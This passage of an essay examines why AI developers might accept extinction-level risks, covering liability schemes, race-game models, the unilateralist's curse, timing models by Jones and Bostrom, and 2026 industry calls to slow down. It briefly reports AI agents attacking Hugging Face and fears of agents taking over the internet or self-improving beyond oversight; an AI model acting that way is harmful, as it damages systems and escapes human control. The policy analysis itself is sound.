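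Ball also points out that victims receive only about half of the money awarded, with most of the rest going to lawyers and administration. A federal scheme for people injured by vaccines delivers about 85 per cent to them. This is a strong argument about compensation but a weaker one about care, since a developer that loses $100 million has the same reason to avoid the next failure whoever receives the money. Unpredictable awards are the more serious problem for care, and Weil's plan could make awards even less predictable, because their size would depend on a catastrophe that the jury had to imagine.

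Ball would instead let developers volunteer for oversight by private organisations that the government licenses. A developer that met their standards would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Several organisations would compete to certify developers, which could encourage better methods but could also reward the most lenient organisations. Ball's plan includes safeguards against that leniency.

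The protection removes less deterrence when the harm is too large for the developer to pay for. If a customer used a model to cause a $10 trillion disaster, the developer could pay for very little of it even without the protection. But a developer whose model was used to steal $50 million could otherwise have been made to pay in full by a lawsuit.

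## Why would developers risk a catastrophe that would kill them too?

A chief executive whose AI system killed everyone would die too, along with family and friends. Bankruptcy could not reduce that loss, and no contract could shift it to a customer. A developer with $1 billion may have little reason to worry about a trillion-dollar lawsuit, but its leaders have good reason to worry about their own deaths. So it might seem that they would try hardest to prevent the worst failures.

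Suppose a king orders a new vaccine for all his subjects, although some scholars warn that it will kill them. He takes the same injection and will die if he is wrong, so his subjects might think they need no better guarantee.

The guarantee is good if a bad vaccine would kill everyone within a week. But suppose it would harm only one person in ten, or kill people ten years later, and a neighbouring country has offered the king a fortune to accept it. He would have a strong motive to persuade himself that it was safe, which would be easy because the harm is uncertain or delayed. Higher stakes might even make him try harder to persuade himself, because he would need a better excuse for taking the risk.

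A shared catastrophe also lacks one advantage of Hammurabi's law, which removed careless builders and left careful ones to build the next house. A disaster that kills everyone leaves nobody to learn from it, so fear of it has to make developers careful enough to prevent the first one.

### One death among eight billion

Suppose, using invented figures, that delaying a new model by a year would cut the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points and cost the chief executive $100 million in personal wealth. Even if the chief executive values their own survival and that of their family at $10 billion, the reduction in risk is worth only $10 million to them. The delay would prevent 8 million expected deaths among the world's 8 billion people, worth $80 trillion at the usual American figure of $10 million per life.

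The chief executive would accept the delay if it cut the risk by more than 1 percentage point, so fear of death protects other people from large risks. But this chief executive would turn down any delay that prevented fewer than 80 million expected deaths, and would not have to be unusually reckless to do so. Most people accept small risks to their own lives for money or convenience, but a developer's decision imposes the same risk on everybody else.

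Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Someone who fears only for the people they know gives that loss no weight.

### Rivals who will build it anyway

Fear of dying also deters developers much less if a rival will take the risk anyway. Suppose that a chief executive values survival at 100 and that winning the race to build powerful AI would add 10. If only one company builds it, there is a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies. If two companies race, the chance is 22 per cent and each is equally likely to win. The table shows what the chief executive can expect on average.

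| The chief executive's choice | The rival abstains | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 100 | 80 |
| Build | 88 | 81.9 |

Building alone is a bad choice, because an 80 per cent chance of 110 is worth only 88, less than the 100 the chief executive has if nobody builds. But if the rival builds, abstaining leaves the chief executive with an 80 per cent chance of 100, which is worth 80. Joining the race lowers the chance of survival to 78 per cent but adds, on average, half of the prize, which brings the value to 81.9. For the chief executive, the chance of winning outweighs the extra 2 percentage points of risk, but that extra risk also means 160 million more expected deaths in the rest of the world.

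Elon Musk has described a similar choice. In June 2025 he said he had held back from AI for fear of making "Terminator real", but then realised that it was coming whether or not he took part, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote him in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, the online supplement to their book.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers to players in a game where each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The example gives more reason for hope, because a chief executive who was sure the rival would not build would not build either. On these figures, building makes sense only if the rival is more than about 86 per cent likely to build. Two frightened rivals could therefore stay out of the race if each could check that the other was staying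 out.

A larger prize makes the problem harder. If winning adds 30 instead of 10, building alone is worth 104. When a rival builds, building too is worth 89.7, compared with 80 for abstaining. Each company then builds regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up worse off than if neither had built. To avoid this, they would need an agreement with penalties for breaking it.

### A model of the race

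Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, developed a fuller model in which teams choose how careful to be. Each of n teams has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so choosing a lower s helps a weaker team overtake a stronger one. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

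A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures *enmity*. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how able any team is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

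s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With five teams, full enmity and μ equal to 2, s is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own ability, and when every team knows the ability of all the others too. The table applies their formulas to a race in which μ is 2. The lowest enmity in the table, 0.09, is that of the chief executive who values survival at 100 and winning at 110.

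| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0% | 10% | 4% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0% | 2% | 11% |

This supports the shared-death argument fairly well. People who would much rather lose than die have low enmity, and with two fully informed teams, low enmity reduces the chance of disaster from 42 to 4 per cent. A 4 per cent chance of killing everyone is still an enormous risk.

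Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception in the table occurs when each team knows only its own ability and enmity is low. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

More information about teams' abilities also tends to increase the danger. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions, while a team that knows nothing about ability has to consider that it might win without cutting them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams to reduce enmity, and merging projects to reduce the number of competitors.

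Their teams know exactly how dangerous their systems are and choose the risk with open eyes. Real developers have to guess.

### The most optimistic developer builds first

Suppose ten companies could each build a system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. Their leaders all want to live, and each company will build only if its leaders think the risk is below 5 per cent. They study the question honestly, but each company has a one in ten chance of arriving at an estimate that low. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them builds.

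When any one of several people can take a risk alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it is taken, and that person is probably wrong about the danger. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. Fear of death does not restrain the most optimistic person, because they do not expect to die.

A company could partly protect itself by treating its rivals' caution as evidence of danger. If nine well-informed competitors have refused to build something, the tenth company should wonder what it has missed. This helps much less once several companies are building it, because each can take the others' confidence as a sign that the danger is small.

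Yudkowsky and Soares think a similar process selected the people who run AI companies. The two spoke to many of these people before the companies existed, and say that almost all had seen the arguments that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be lethal. They say that some people in 2015 expected that making such a system safe would be very hard, but that none of those people founded OpenAI.

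### Builders who say they might die

Several AI developers have given alarming estimates of the risk, so optimism cannot fully explain why they take it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of a catastrophe for civilisation at between 10 and 25 per cent. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the people building these systems sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed and put his own estimate above 10 per cent within ten years.

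A few people in the field do not think human extinction would be much of a loss. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI systems killed and replaced us. Someone who sincerely believes it would not be so bad is unlikely to be deterred by the risk of dying with everyone else.

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that most builders would hate such a catastrophe but have grown used to the idea. They point out that engineers usually design a bridge so that its chance of serious failure over 50 years is below 1 in 100,000. A 10 per cent chance of collapse would horrify those engineers, yet AI researchers casually discuss estimates that high for a catastrophe caused by AI.

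Other professions have become used to needless danger too. From the 1950s, anaesthetics killed 1 to 10 in every 10,000 patients, and the rate barely changed for more than two decades. Anaesthetists had plenty of research on safety, but they seem to have regarded the deaths as unavoidable because the rate was good by the medical standards of the time. Simple monitoring standards later helped reduce the death rate about a hundredfold.

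People can also accept an argument without it feeling real to them. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many founders never imagined their own friends and children dying, because nothing like it had happened to anyone they knew. In 2015, talking about the end of the world could attract attention and money, while treating it as an emergency mostly drew puzzled looks. If they are right, a founder could say that AI might kill everyone without expecting it the way a person expects traffic when crossing a road. Akerlof and Dickens's theory that people talk themselves out of fear so they can live with a dangerous job supports this explanation, as does Midgley's faith in leaded petrol.

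The best reply is that a calm person may have understood the risk and decided to take it. A heart surgeon can calmly discuss a 10 per cent death rate, and is not reckless to operate if the patient would otherwise die soon. Amodei argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. Someone who believes that can take the danger seriously and still build AI. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they are guessing about what other people think and feel, and it is hard to see what a developer could say to prove them wrong.

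The comparison with surgery also has weaknesses. A surgeon knows the death rate from thousands of earlier operations, while nobody has built a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a developer's estimate to that of a contractor who has never built a bridge but promises at most a 20 per cent chance of trouble. The patient has also agreed to the operation, while many of the people a superintelligence could kill have not agreed to its development.

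### What a builder might gain

In the race example, the prize for winning was worth only a tenth as much as survival. A larger prize could tempt even a person who fully understood the danger. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction it would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent yearly chance of killing everyone. People should use it for longer as long as

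yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

He measures the value of a year of life in years of a person's consumption. For an average American this value is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. The left side is then 6 per cent, so the gamble is worth taking. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, the left side would be 12 per cent, and people should stop at once.

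As people grow richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, they should keep developing AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If the value of extra money falls faster, as economists often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent total risk of extinction.

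On the second assumption, the rich should be much more cautious than the poor. By Jones's formula, an average American would accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7 per cent for 10 per cent growth, but someone who spends ten times as much would accept only 0.14 per cent. AI founders are mostly very rich, so if they stood to gain only money, they should be among the people least willing to accept such a risk.

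Longer life makes up for a risk of death more directly than extra money does, and even billionaires cannot buy much of it. In a second version of the model, people face a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt AI. Under the more cautious assumption about money, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent for faster growth alone, but up to 29 per cent if AI also halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

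Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this much further. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since everyone alive today will otherwise die of something. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, but that superintelligence could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, with a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

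(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

This does not mean Bostrom thinks a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying now, and his later models allow for such caution. They also allow for waiting while researchers make AI safer. Suppose, in the simplest of these models, the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. By his formula, people would live longest on average if they waited about eight months and then accepted a 19 per cent risk.

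Bostrom's choice to consider only people alive now matters a great deal. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should, because individuals die of old age and humanity does not. Suppose that waiting a year would cut the risk from AI from 10 to 9 per cent. A person with a 2.5 per cent chance of dying of other causes during that year has a 90 per cent chance of surviving if the launch happens now and an 88.7 per cent chance if it happens a year later. If humanity's other extinction risks total 0.1 per cent a year, waiting raises its chance of survival from 90 to 90.9 per cent.

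Fear of death can therefore make a developer hurry. This is a serious problem for the shared-death argument, which assumes that people who want to live will be careful. But the calculation depends on AI delivering enormous medical progress quickly, and a chief executive who doubted that would have much less reason to rush.

Amodei has personal reasons to hope for cures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived, and that he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated 50 years earlier. The cures he hopes for would save other people too, so these experiences don't make his motives selfish. But someone who has lost a parent in this way may feel the harm of delay more vividly than the risk of extinction.

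Some people don't want to take the gamble, but a developer that goes ahead makes that choice for them. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he hopes to reach 65 without dying in an AI catastrophe, and that he finds Bostrom's and Amodei's arguments for speed abhorrent. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people generally have more to gain from an early launch than the young do, but Häggström may weigh the odds differently or care more about people who come after him.

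Bostrom favours moving quickly until the technology exists and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully, because researchers could learn most from studying the real system. He notes that people who take part in a successful launch might gain an unusually large share of the profits and glory. His calculations leave that out, so they may understate how tempting the gamble is to a founder.

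### The calls to slow down

By mid-2026, many developers were publicly asking for help to slow down. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic proposed a worldwide agreement to pause or slow development of the most advanced models. The company feared that AI would soon be able to improve itself without human oversight.

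On 28 July employees of several developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". An unofficial copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 1,134 signatories that day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. By the next day the total had passed 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

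In an open letter, frontier lab employees ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes their explanation that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". A chief executive who joins the race only because a rival is in it is responding to this pressure.

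Signing was a modest step. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories asked for the ability to brake, not for a pause. The letter committed no company to anything, and the signatories disagreed with one another. Still, 267 of them kept their names off the public list, which may mean that some expected repercussions for signing.

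In September Amodei went further and said that developers had to slow down. His reasons were that AI was advancing much faster because it had begun to help build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He proposed letting outside evaluators work inside each company, having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then.

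OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also seems to have reacted strongly to the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios, he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. Shortly before he helped to found OpenAI in 2015, he wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. A near miss that hurt nobody may therefore have affected him more than knowing for a decade that AI might kill him, as Yudkowsky and Soares's account would predict.

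The timing of the slowdown and Altman's later denial that any single incident caused it are consistent with other explanations. AI had become much more capable by 2026, so a well-informed person who had always taken the danger seriously might also have waited until then to slow down.

### Whose interests a slowdown serves

Critics suspect that the companies are calling for a slowdown because it would be good for business. Trent thinks that slowing the frontier would work "like a moat" by protecting the companies already there, and that talk of extinction is Anthropic's marketing. A company in first place has an obvious reason to want everyone to slow down together, and Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had boasted of a potential $30 trillion market.

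The marketing theory does not explain why warnings came from people who had nothing to sell, or why some gave up money to issue them. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose millions of dollars in OpenAI shares to speak freely after leaving the company. If talk of extinction were such good advertising, every company would have used it, but Yann LeCun spent years mocking it when he was Meta's chief AI scientist.

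Karpf's argument is harder to dismiss because it does not require Amodei to be insincere. A frightened chief executive and a greedy one could make the same proposal. In the race example, both companies would rather have a reliable agreement to abstain, which gives each 100, than a race, which gives each 81.9. Musk and Altman also welcomed Amodei's September proposal, although Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI. That is weak evidence against the idea that the plan served only the leader, but established companies could all benefit from rules that made it harder for newcomers to catch up.

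A developer gives better evidence of fear when it accepts a disadvantage that its rivals do not share. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators is a small disadvantage, because it exposes the company to criticism but does not by itself slow its work. OpenAI gave up more when it paused for two weeks in August, though its own safety policy may have required the pause anyway. Karpf notes in his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. A delay would have been convincing evidence of fear, but even a worried company would want the money if it believed it had to stay at the frontier to make AI safer.

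Karpf also doubts that evaluators can do much without legal backing. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. Whether AI needs the same threat of punishment depends partly on how much a company gains by winning. In the race example, when winning added 10, each company would keep the agreement as long as it could see the other keeping it, and evaluators might be enough. But when winning added 30, each would break the agreement even if it was sure the other would keep it.

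Amodei seems to accept that voluntary promises will not be enough. His September essay asked governments to require other leading companies to admit evaluators. His second essay, published in November, sets out principles for legislation that include compulsory risk assessments and a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Such a law would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, even when Anthropic's leaders felt less afraid.
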